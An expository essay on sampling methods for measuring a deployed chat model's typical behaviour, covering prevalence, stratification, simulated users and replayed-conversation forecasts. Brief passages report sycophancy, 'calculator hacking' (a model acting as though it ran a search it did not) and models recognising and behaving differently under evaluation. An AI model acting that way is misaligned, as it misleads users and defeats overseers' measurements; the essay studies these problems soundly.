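# How many conversations suffice to characterise a deployed model's typical behaviour

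## What it means to characterise typical behaviour

A deployed language model is an AI system that writes text and that people can already use, usually through a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude. Characterising its typical behaviour means using its conversations to describe how it tends to reply to users. The conversations considered here are ordinary social ones, in which someone has quarrelled with a sister, wants to apologise to a colleague, has good news or is lonely. Nobody can read every such conversation, so the description must be based on a sample. The sample size needed depends on the claim being made, and people can mean quite different things when they say they have characterised a model.

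Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Machine behaviour* (2019), a review article in *Nature*, proposed that scientists study AI systems much as ethologists study animals, with attention to the settings in which the behaviour occurs. They adapted four questions that Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, had asked about animals: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual develops it, what function it serves and how it evolved. Answering any of them requires first establishing what the behaviour is and how regularly it occurs, a more basic task but an awkward one for a chat model. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on the behaviour of language models, with sections on politeness, emotional cues and moral judgment.

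### Why one model gives different replies

A model has no single reply to, say, a user who has fallen out with a friend. Its reply depends on the context, which is everything in the conversation up to that point, including how the user tells the story, what they asked earlier and any instructions the operator put at the start. The reply also varies by chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The same context can therefore produce consolation on one run and a question on the next. A context's elicitation probability for a given behaviour is the probability that a fresh reply to that exact context shows the behaviour.

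van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variation on material close to everyday social life. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models assign the blame. Given identical text again, the models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of cases. Trivial edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that noise. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. So the manner of telling mattered a good deal more than chance did, at least at the fairly low temperature that they used and with a verdict chosen from a short list. A free-form reply has more room to vary.

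How much of a model's variability is due to chance seems to depend on what is measured. Chance played a larger part in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare that put each question to each model ten times per condition. The most common answer accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the quantity of output, it attributes only 4% to the prompt and 34% to sampling. Most of the remaining variance came from the choice of model.

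For a behaviour that a reply either shows or does not show, a little algebra makes the division exact. Write *p(c)* for the elicitation probability of context *c*, and *P* for the average of *p(c)* over all the contexts that users bring. Then *P* is the overall rate of the behaviour, and the variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

*P*(1 − *P*) = Var[*p(c)*] + E[*p(c)*(1 − *p(c)*)]

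Here Var and E stand for the variance and the average over contexts. The first term on the right-hand side is the part due to context, and the second is the part due to random sampling. Suppose *P* is 5%. If one context in twenty produces the behaviour every time and the rest never do, all the variance is due to context. If every context produces it with probability 5%, all the variance is due to sampling. A log of real conversations holds only one reply to each context, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts, has the same limitation. It uses one run per variant of a prompt, so its estimate of prompt sensitivity also includes run-to-run noise. This is acceptable for someone who only wants the overall rate, but finding out what triggers the behaviour requires drawing several replies to the same context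 or altering the context on purpose.

### Population, behaviour type and codebook

An overall rate is an average over some collection of conversations. The target population is the collection that a description claims to cover, and the prevalence of a behaviour is the share of those conversations that show it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how often the company's GPT-5 models misbehave in ChatGPT. Their population was traffic from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, excluding temporary chats, business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with attached files. The figures describe only that traffic, during the period it was collected. The dates matter because, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate changed more during one model's deployment than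 between that model and its successor, although changes to the operator's instructions during deployment complicate the comparison.

How common a behaviour appears depends on which conversations are counted. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 25% of conversations where people sought guidance on relationships, and in 9% of all guidance conversations. Guidance made up roughly 6% of the conversations sampled, and relationships made up 12% of the guidance. The same sycophantic conversations were therefore 25% of relationship guidance and about 0.18% of all conversations sampled.

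The choice of inputs also affects comparisons between models. *RAW* (2026) estimates how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user keeps using the assistant. For one fixed version of GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 percentage points on general traffic and 2.9 points on a pool with additional risky requests, both drawn from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes from recent evaluations generally that a behavioural measurement is meaningful only relative to the inputs that produced it.

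A prevalence also depends on what is counted. A behaviour type is conduct that a reader can recognise in a transcript, such as taking the user's side in a quarrel. A codebook lists and defines the types for human readers or for a grader, which is a language model instructed to label transcripts. How finely the definitions divide conduct affects how reliably readers or graders can apply them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort 100 free-form replies into five kinds of verdict, the two agreed on 66% of them. Agreement rose to 89% when the question was only whether the reply blamed the narrator. If a description relies on fine distinctions, readers may be unable to make them reliably, however many conversations they read.

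In an invented example, people use an assistant for ordinary social conversations, and a codebook lists six types of behaviour. Each type occurs independently of the others, and the conversations are also independent of one another.

| Behaviour type | Prevalence | Average number in 100 conversations | Average number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers reassurance | 40% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 15% | 15 | 1,500 |
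| Takes the user's side without hearing the other party | 5% | 5 | 500 |
| Claims a personal experience | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Discourages contact with a friend | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Endorses a false accusation | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 |

Multiplying the chances of not showing each type gives 48%, so nearly half of the conversations show none of the six. This codebook has no name for what the assistant does in them. The example treats the types as independent to keep the arithmetic easy to check, but in practice an assistant that takes the user's side is presumably more likely to endorse an accusation as well.

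### What to count

Prevalence as defined above is measured per conversation, but published figures often use a different unit. Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. For GPT-5.4, the rate for the type they call "Claims Real-World Experiences" was 34.5 per 100,000. If every conversation has ten replies, this could mean that about 0.34% of conversations contain such a claim, if the claims fall independently on replies, or about 0.03%, if a conversation with one such claim has one in every reply. Determining which figure is closer requires knowing which turns belong to the same conversation.

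Counting users instead of messages changes the figure again. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, compared with 0.03% of messages. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. A user who sends many messages is counted even if only one of them qualifies. These estimates cover signs in what users write and don't measure how the model replied.

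The same is true of the model's own behaviour. In the invented example, the assistant claims a personal experience in only 1% of conversations, but a user who has fifty conversations with it has about a 39% chance of seeing this at least once. The right unit depends on the concern. If the worry is that one bad reply may damage a friendship, the share of users who ever receive one is more relevant than the share of replies.

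How much weight to give heavy users is a less visible choice. A sample of conversations is far more likely to include someone who talks to the assistant daily than someone who tried it once. Anthropic began with a million conversations and filtered for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. This keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result, but the result no longer describes the average conversation.

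### Four things that "characterise" can mean

With these terms we can separate four claims. An inventory lists which behaviours occur. A frequency gives how often each occurs, and an account describes when and why. An absence claim is that a behaviour does not occur, or is rarer than some bound.

A single clear transcript is enough to put a behaviour on an inventory, but finding one may take many conversations. In the invented example, the first case of reassurance appears after two or three conversations on average, and the first false accusation after 10,000. A complete inventory can therefore require far more conversations than a partial one. It is also hard to tell when the inventory is complete, because a reader who has found four of the six types has no direct sign that two are missing.

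Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires observing it several times. A reader who finds one claim of personal experience in 100 conversations would naturally estimate its rate at 1%. But the chance of finding exactly one case is about 16% if the true rate is 0.2% and about 15% if it is 3%, so the finding hardly distinguishes between rates that differ fifteenfold. The same 100 conversations would give a tolerably accurate estimate for reassurance, which occurs in about 40% of them, so whether a sample is large enough depends on which behaviour in the codebook is being measured.

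An account needs cases on both sides of a comparison. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against the model and in 9% where the user did not. Detecting such a difference requires enough conversations with and without pushback, and enough sycophancy in each group. In the invented example, the assistant takes the user's side in about five of 100 conversations. If users push back in a fifth of conversations, and pushback makes no difference, only about one of those five will include pushback. The comparison also doesn't explain the difference by itself. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy makes it hard for the model to stay neutral under pressure, but people may also push back more in the kinds of quarrel where the model would have sided with them anyway. Changing the context while keeping the quarrel the same, as van Nuenen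 and Sachdeva did, gives better evidence about causes than reading any number of additional logs.

The absence of a behaviour is the hardest of these claims to support. No sample can show that a behaviour has probability zero, only that rates above some bound are implausible. Someone who reads 100 conversations with the invented assistant has a 99% chance of seeing no false accusation endorsed, so not seeing one is almost no evidence that it never happens. Williams and colleagues tested for absence properly by registering a hypothesis before they inspected the traffic: that it contained no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above roughly 0.003%. The test required about 700,000 sampled items and the assumption that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. The assumption matters as much as the sample, because reading more transcripts does not help if the reader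 would not recognise the behaviour.

### Typical for whom

The obvious reading of "typical" is "common", under which reassurance is typical of the invented assistant and discouraging contact with a friend is not.

Suppose instead that 0.2% of conversations come from people who have told the assistant that it is their only confidant, and that it discourages contact with a friend in half of those conversations and in no others. The overall prevalence is still 0.1%, but the behaviour is typical of the assistant's conversations with these people.

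Milder versions of this occur in practice. Anthropic's average was 9%, but the figure for guidance on spirituality was 38%. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users across several domains, and that aggregate assessments do not show the gap. An average is not meant to describe small groups, but people who ask how a model usually behaves often want to know how it will behave towards them or somebody they are worried about.

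It is better to treat "typical" as incomplete until a population is specified. In the altered example, the behaviour is both rare across all social conversations and usual among people with no other confidant. The second fact is harder to establish. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about two from the isolated group, and one of those would show the behaviour, which a reader could easily dismiss as an oddity. To learn that it is the norm for these users, somebody has to think of the group beforehand and look for its conversations, or else read a very large number of conversations from all users.

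## Which conversations to examine

Searching a log for one group's conversations produces a collection that doesn't have the proportions of ordinary traffic, so a count of cases in it doesn't show how common a behaviour is. A random draw keeps the proportions but may contain almost nothing about the group. The six main ways to obtain conversations handle this trade-off differently.

| Kind of sample | How a researcher obtains it | Claims it supports best |
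|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Draw from a log, with the same chance for every conversation | How often fairly common behaviour occurs |
| Stratified | Divide the log into groups and draw at random within each | Rates within groups, and the overall rate after reweighting |
| Purposive | Pick cases for what they can show | Which behaviours occur, and in what circumstances |
| Written test prompts | Compose messages and submit them to the model | What a chosen context produces |
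| Simulated users | Have a language model play the user | What can happen over several turns |
| Replayed conversations | Cut real conversations short and have another model reply | How often a model not yet released would show a behaviour |

### Random samples and the share of social talk

You don't need to know what triggers a behaviour to estimate its prevalence from a simple random sample. The triggers appear about as often in the sample as in the log, so the share of sampled conversations with the behaviour estimates its prevalence directly.

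Most of a random sample will be irrelevant to someone studying quarrels and loneliness. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each and had a language model classify it. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for another 0.4%. A random sample of 1,000 messages would therefore include about 19 on relationships and personal reflection. Consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is still about 50 million messages a day.

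An earlier analysis by Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. It drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues believe made it unrepresentative. That seems right, since people are presumably more likely to post about confiding in a chatbot than about having it translate an email.

The ChatGPT sample also leaves out people who gave their age as under 18, users who opted out of training, logged-out users and deleted conversations. If people tend to delete conversations that embarrass them, these gaps could matter more for social talk than for spreadsheet work. A random sample represents only the log it came from, so a claim about lonely teenagers has to be based on a log that includes them.

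### Stratifying and reweighting

A stratified sample gets around the shortage of social conversations. The researcher divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each, taking as many from a small stratum as the question requires. To recover the overall rate, they weight each stratum's rate by its share of the traffic:

*P* = Σ *W*ₕ *p*ₕ

Here *W*ₕ is the share of the target population in stratum *h*, *p*ₕ is the rate of the behaviour within that stratum, and the sum runs over all strata.

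Suppose relationship talk makes up 5% of traffic and shows some behaviour in 2% of conversations, while everything else shows it in 0.05%. The overall rate is

(0.05 × 2%) + (0.95 × 0.05%) = 0.1% + 0.0475% = 0.1475%.

Someone who reads equal numbers of conversations from the two strata and forgets the weights will report a rate of 1.025%, the plain average of 2% and 0.05%. That is about seven times the true rate, and reading more conversations in the same proportions will not correct the error.

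Stratifying mostly adds knowledge of the small stratum. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 500 on relationships, and on average ten of those would show the behaviour. Splitting the 10,000 evenly between relationship conversations and the rest gives 5,000 on relationships and about 100 cases, enough to start examining what the cases have in common.

The estimate of the overall rate improves much less than the estimate for relationship talk. The other 5,000 conversations contain two or three cases on average, and after weighting, each of these cases counts nineteen times as much as one from relationship talk. If they happen to contain five, the estimate of the overall rate rises from about 0.15% to about 0.2%. A researcher who mainly wants the overall rate should draw more of the sample from the large stratum.

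### What a filter misses

Dividing traffic into strata requires a filter, usually a language model or a list of keywords, and the filter's mistakes cause errors in both the estimated share of traffic in each stratum and the estimated rate of a behaviour within it.

The classifier behind the 1.9% figure assigns each message to exactly one of 24 categories. A request to draft an apology to a colleague would probably go under "Personal Writing or Communication", and a question about how to make up with a friend could go under "How-To Advice". A message from someone who just wants company may be labelled "Greetings and Chitchat". So 1.9% is better read as the share of messages whose main topic is relationships or the self, which may leave out other messages that concern the user's social life.

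Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted, and classed 11% as "Expressing", meaning that the user asked for neither information nor a task. This category doesn't measure social talk either, because it includes 9% of work-related messages and presumably plain thank-yous.

The conversations that a filter misses may differ from those it catches. For example, a model can take sides when a user asks whether they were unfair to their sister, but it also takes sides when the user asks for an angry message to her and it writes the message well. A sample of only advice requests will miss the writing requests.

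Reading a random sample of the conversations the filter rejected gives an estimate of how many social ones it missed. Suppose the filter flags 2% of conversations as social, all correctly, and a reader finds 30 social ones among 1,000 random unflagged conversations. That is 3% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.9% of all traffic, so the filter has missed more than half of the social conversations. This would not be surprising for a keyword list, because lonely people may not use the word "lonely".

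### Choosing cases on purpose

In purposive sampling, the researcher chooses cases for what they can show. In one form of it, maximum variation sampling, the researcher chooses cases that differ as widely as possible in ways that seem likely to matter. For conversations about quarrels, these might be who the other person is, who was at fault, how angry the user sounds and how long the conversation has gone on.

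Suppose users describe twenty very different quarrels to an assistant, and it never asks for the other person's side. This failure probably doesn't depend on any one of those circumstances. Twenty random conversations would be weaker evidence that the pattern holds broadly, because they might all be rather alike. But the twenty quarrels still can't show how common the pattern is, because the researcher decided how many of each kind to include.

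Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, combined random and purposive selection. They wanted a list of the ways in which ChatGPT's replies resemble those of a person, and collected material in three stages:

- They drew 1,000 replies at random from WildChat.
- They drew another 1,000 WildChat replies that contained words common in human-like language, such as "I", "my", "you" and "we".
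- With ChatGPT's help, they wrote 100 prompts meant to elicit human-like replies, and submitted them to several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Some asked directly about inner states, some approached the matter indirectly, and others set up a role for the model to play.

Two researchers coded the replies, and the whole team settled the categories in joint sessions. The final list had 17 behaviours, including empathy, connection-building, claims of autonomy and references to having a body.

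This design is sensible for an inventory. The random replies protect against the researchers' preconceptions, and the prompts bring out behaviour that ordinary users seldom provoke. The keyword stage may have added less than intended, because "you" and "your" are so common in assistants' replies that the filter can't have excluded much.

The list supports the claim that each of the 17 behaviours occurred at least once, as these coders read the replies. Their reading was generous, as they say themselves. For example, they counted a reply beginning "I see" as a reference to embodiment because seeing is a bodily act. A stricter codebook would give a shorter list from the same replies.

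The paper calls human-like language "pervasive" in these models but reports no frequencies. Counts from the random thousand could have tested that claim. If a behaviour appeared in 10 of the random replies and 60 of the keyword replies, its estimated prevalence in WildChat would be 1%, and the pooled figure of 3.5% would not describe any population. The keyword replies could contribute to an estimate if the share of WildChat replies containing the keywords were known, because they would then form a stratum. The replies to the 100 written prompts can't, because those prompts are not a known share of any traffic.

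### Written test prompts

Unlike logs, written prompts let a researcher submit the same one fifty times to estimate the probability that it elicits a behaviour, or change one detail of a quarrel to see whether the model's verdict changes, much as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with Reddit posts. Such tests provide good evidence of when a behaviour occurs.

The average over a set of prompts depends on which prompts the author chose. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of real user messages that had previously led a model to misbehave. In figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 produced hateful content in 11.7% of its replies to these prompts, about a thousand times its rate of about 0.011% in ChatGPT. Dividing the rate on the prompts by a thousand would not reliably give the rate in ChatGPT for other models, because the ratio changes. With the next model, GPT-5.1, the rate in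 ChatGPT more than tripled, while the rate on the prompts rose by about a third.

Reweighting the written prompts, so that each stands for a stratum of real traffic, corrects this only if the prompts elicit the behaviour about as often as the real messages in their stratum do. Checking that requires looking at real messages.

### Simulated users

A written prompt tests one reply or a fixed series of replies. To study how a conversation develops, researchers often have a second language model play the user, which costs little and doesn't expose anyone's private information. So far, simulated users mostly don't act like real ones, which limits what these conversations can show about typical behaviour.

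Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, gave nine language models the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from real WildChat conversations. Each model had to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would stop there. In the main experiment, on 2,000 English conversations, the real user had stopped in 62% of cases. The models continued in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and were worse than a coin toss at predicting which users would stop.

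The simulators' messages also bore little resemblance to the real ones in wording, grammar, meaning and style. This is partly because the task is difficult. When twelve of the researchers tried it, they did better than the models only on grammar and on predicting when users stop. More worryingly for sampling, the simulators came closest to users who already wrote rather like a language model, politely and with few typing errors. A set of simulated conversations would therefore under-represent people who write curtly or carelessly.

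The nine models were open-weight, mostly from 2024, and newer models may do better. Greater capability doesn't guarantee better simulation, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a standard test of assistants that carry out tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and showed little realistic frustration, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the 451 people were themselves playing a role. People with a real stake in the outcome can lose interest and abandon the goal, which this kind of simulated user cannot do.

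Excessive cooperation by simulated users is a serious flaw in studies of social conversation. Anthropic found sycophancy twice as often where users pushed back against the model. If simulated users seldom push back, they will make a model look less sycophantic than it is, and running more simulated conversations will only make the wrong figure more precise. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluations with simulated users gave poor estimates of performance and hid differences between demographic groups. It proposes comparing whole distributions by clustering the behaviour of real and simulated users and checking whether the clusters have similar sizes. This is the right kind of check for estimating a frequency.

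Simulation can still be useful when nobody claims that it is representative. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 conversations. They instructed the simulated chatbot to show a particular behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have a sister, and crossed 16 such conditions with seven uses picked purposively from a list of 57. They used simulation because conversations of this sort are sparse in public data.

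People rated the chatbots in these conversations as slightly more natural than their counterparts in 70 real-world conversations. This is weak evidence of realism, because 30 of the 70 were conversations between humans, and the difference came mainly from 39 conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Even if each conversation looks natural, a set can contain different kinds of conversation in quite the wrong proportions.

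Since the researchers dictated the behaviour, the collection can't show how often a chatbot does these things unprompted. It is useful for testing a grader, though, because a reader knows roughly what each transcript should contain. An automated judge found the intended behaviour in 84% of conversations overall, but in only 56% of those where the chatbot was supposed to make moral pronouncements. Either the chatbot often failed to make them or the judge failed to notice them, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

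### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids inventing users by borrowing the conversations that real users have already had. Williams and colleagues use it to forecast how a new model will behave before anyone outside the company talks to it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the recent traffic of the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
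2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, in search of kinds of misbehaviour that the codebook doesn't yet list.
4. Add any new kind of interest to the codebook, fix the instructions for every grader and measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

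Because the sample is drawn by message, a conversation with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one. This works for estimating a rate per reply, but estimating a rate per conversation would require different weights.

Only the last reply comes from the new model. If it would have calmed an angry user at the start, it still has to answer the angry message that followed the old model's clumsier attempt. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, although one would expect this mismatch to matter a good deal in emotional conversations.

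Williams and colleagues also measured the problem directly for GPT-5.4. They had it reply to conversations begun with its predecessor and to conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. In an otherwise perfect simulation, the largest error from using the predecessor's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. This figure covers all of their ChatGPT traffic, and social talk is a small part of that traffic.

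### How accurate the forecasts were

The tests covered 20 categories of misbehaviour and used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

One test was whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. When the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of 13, about the same as guessing.

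OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than a hundred, and a forecast that got only the orders of magnitude right would also produce a high correlation.

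On the test that the researchers had registered in advance, the simulation failed to beat a harder baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but nobody can identify them until the new model's rates are known after release. The simulation also predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

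The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast, while using the old model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves real traffic, which they have since fixed. Tools whose results depend on information outside the conversation remain harder to simulate.

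That harder problem should affect conversations about a quarrel less, because they seldom need tools. But only one category deals directly with the model's relationship to the user, replies that foster harmful emotional reliance, and the forecast for it was about a third of the actual rate.

The audit for unlisted behaviour has even less evidence behind it. A retrospective run on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that it would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. At the scale of these experiments, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000.

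### Whether the model can recognise a test

Another advantage of replaying conversations over using written tests is that the model has little reason to suspect it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects an evaluation, the evaluation makes its ordinary behaviour look better than it is.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of replayed conversations, and between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, a user was informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

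A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unasked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. These statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of tests, one for scheming and one for gaming the task.

The traditional tests covered coding, mathematics and staged temptations to misbehave, but not social life, and the detector relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A well-written test message about a row with a flatmate might not be recognised as a test. Anyone who relies on such messages could check this by mixing them with real ones and asking a model to pick out the tests.

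### Public conversations for outsiders

Most researchers have no access to a company's logs. The obvious substitute is WildChat, which holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised conversations published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with the models' actual rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic. Predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category. These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but an average can hide large errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan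 and Carroll, 2026) reports a related analysis that included two more models, in which 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. With an estimate of 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be 1 or 100 per 100,000.

Some of the graders use the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Withholding it from those graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

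It is uncertain how well WildChat would serve for studying social conversation. The errors were far larger for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks, so a study of ordinary talk should be less affected. But about two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who expect their conversations to be published may also withhold things they would tell an assistant in private. Anthis and colleagues complain that public collections of this kind contain few companionship-style exchanges. A researcher could stratify WildChat to find the social conversations it does contain, but weighting cannot replace the long, personal conversations that people did not donate.

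Rankings of models seem to depend less on the choice of conversations than rates do. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods ranked these eleven almost identically, despite using very different conversations. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why, but suggest that both may mainly measure general quality. An outsider who only wants to know which of two models behaves better may therefore be able to use a fairly unrepresentative sample.

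### How long a sample stays valid

Changes in what users talk about can alter the overall rate of a behaviour even when the model stays the same. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% to 73%, according to Chatterji and colleagues, mostly because existing users changed their habits. If relationship talk in the earlier example grew from 5% to 10% of traffic, the overall rate would rise from 0.1475% to 0.245% with no change in the model's behaviour. A researcher who had only the overall rate might conclude that the model had got worse. Keeping the rate for each stratum would let them correct the figure by updating each stratum's share of traffic.

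The model's replies can also change, for instance when the operator edits its instructions. Either kind of change could explain why the typical category in the OpenAI data varied more within one deployment than between models. The largest changes, however, came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations for their forecasts from a long period, hoping to cover seasonal variation, but later thought the most recent traffic might have been better.

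The sample of GPT-5.4's traffic contained about 700,000 conversations but covered only two weeks in March 2026. A sample that large gives precise rates for those two weeks, but it doesn't show how the model behaved in June. To support a claim about a model's behaviour over a year, it would be better to spread the same number of conversations across the year and start a new sample when the company replaces the model.

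## How many conversations are needed to estimate the rate of a known behaviour

Once a researcher has chosen which conversations to draw from, and over what period, the prevalence of a single well-defined behaviour is the easiest quantity to plan a sample for. The researcher draws *n* conversations at random, finds the behaviour in *k* of them and estimates the prevalence as *k*/*n*. Another random sample would give a slightly different estimate, but the difference is likely to be smaller with larger samples.

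### The margin of error

If the conversations are independent and the true prevalence is *p*, the estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly its typical distance from the true rate. In a large sample, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. Setting the acceptable margin *e* equal to *z* standard errors, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and solving for *n* gives

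*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50%, so a researcher with no idea of the rate can use that value to be safe. A margin of five percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.2, or 385 conversations. The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so 385 is enough whether the log holds a million conversations or a billion. The number required rises quickly as the margin narrows, reaching 9,604 for a margin of one point.

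A margin of five percentage points is sensible for reassurance, which the invented assistant offers in 40% of its social conversations, but useless for discouraging contact with a friend, which it does in 0.1%. Someone who knows only that the rate is below 5% can't tell this assistant from one that does it nearly fifty times as often. With *p* at 0.1%, the formula gives an *n* of two. This is technically correct but unhelpful, since a researcher who reads two conversations and guesses zero is within five points of the true rate.

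For rare behaviour it makes more sense to fix the margin as a fraction *r* of the rate itself. Substituting *e* = *rp* gives

*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/(*r*²*p*)

| Behaviour type | Prevalence | Conversations for a margin of 5 points | Conversations for a margin of one fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers reassurance | 40% | 369 | 145 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 15% | 196 | 545 |
| Takes the user's side without hearing the other party | 5% | 73 | 1,825 |
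| Claims a personal experience | 1% | 16 | 9,508 |
| Discourages contact with a friend | 0.1% | 2 | 95,944 |
| Endorses a false accusation | 0.01% | 1 | 960,304 |

The values in the two columns change in opposite directions. In the last column, every rare type requires a sample large enough to contain about 96 cases on average, because *np* is close to *z*²/*r*² when *p* is small. For a margin of half the rate, about 15 cases are enough. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of cases found, and sampling more conversations helps mainly because it finds more cases.

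This also suggests a stopping rule for when the prevalence is unknown, which is to draw conversations until a fixed number of cases has turned up. The estimate then changes slightly, from *k*/*n* to (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), because the last conversation is always a case.

### Intervals for small counts

Most people report *k*/*n* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the observed share in place of the unknown *p* to calculate the standard error. This normal-approximation interval works well for a large sample and a rate in the middle of the range, but it is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. If *k* is zero, the calculated standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the behaviour were certain never to occur. With one, two or three cases in 100 conversations, the interval extends below zero.

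Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval and its alternatives on simulated data. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets at each rate for samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 observations, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and it did worse in smaller samples.

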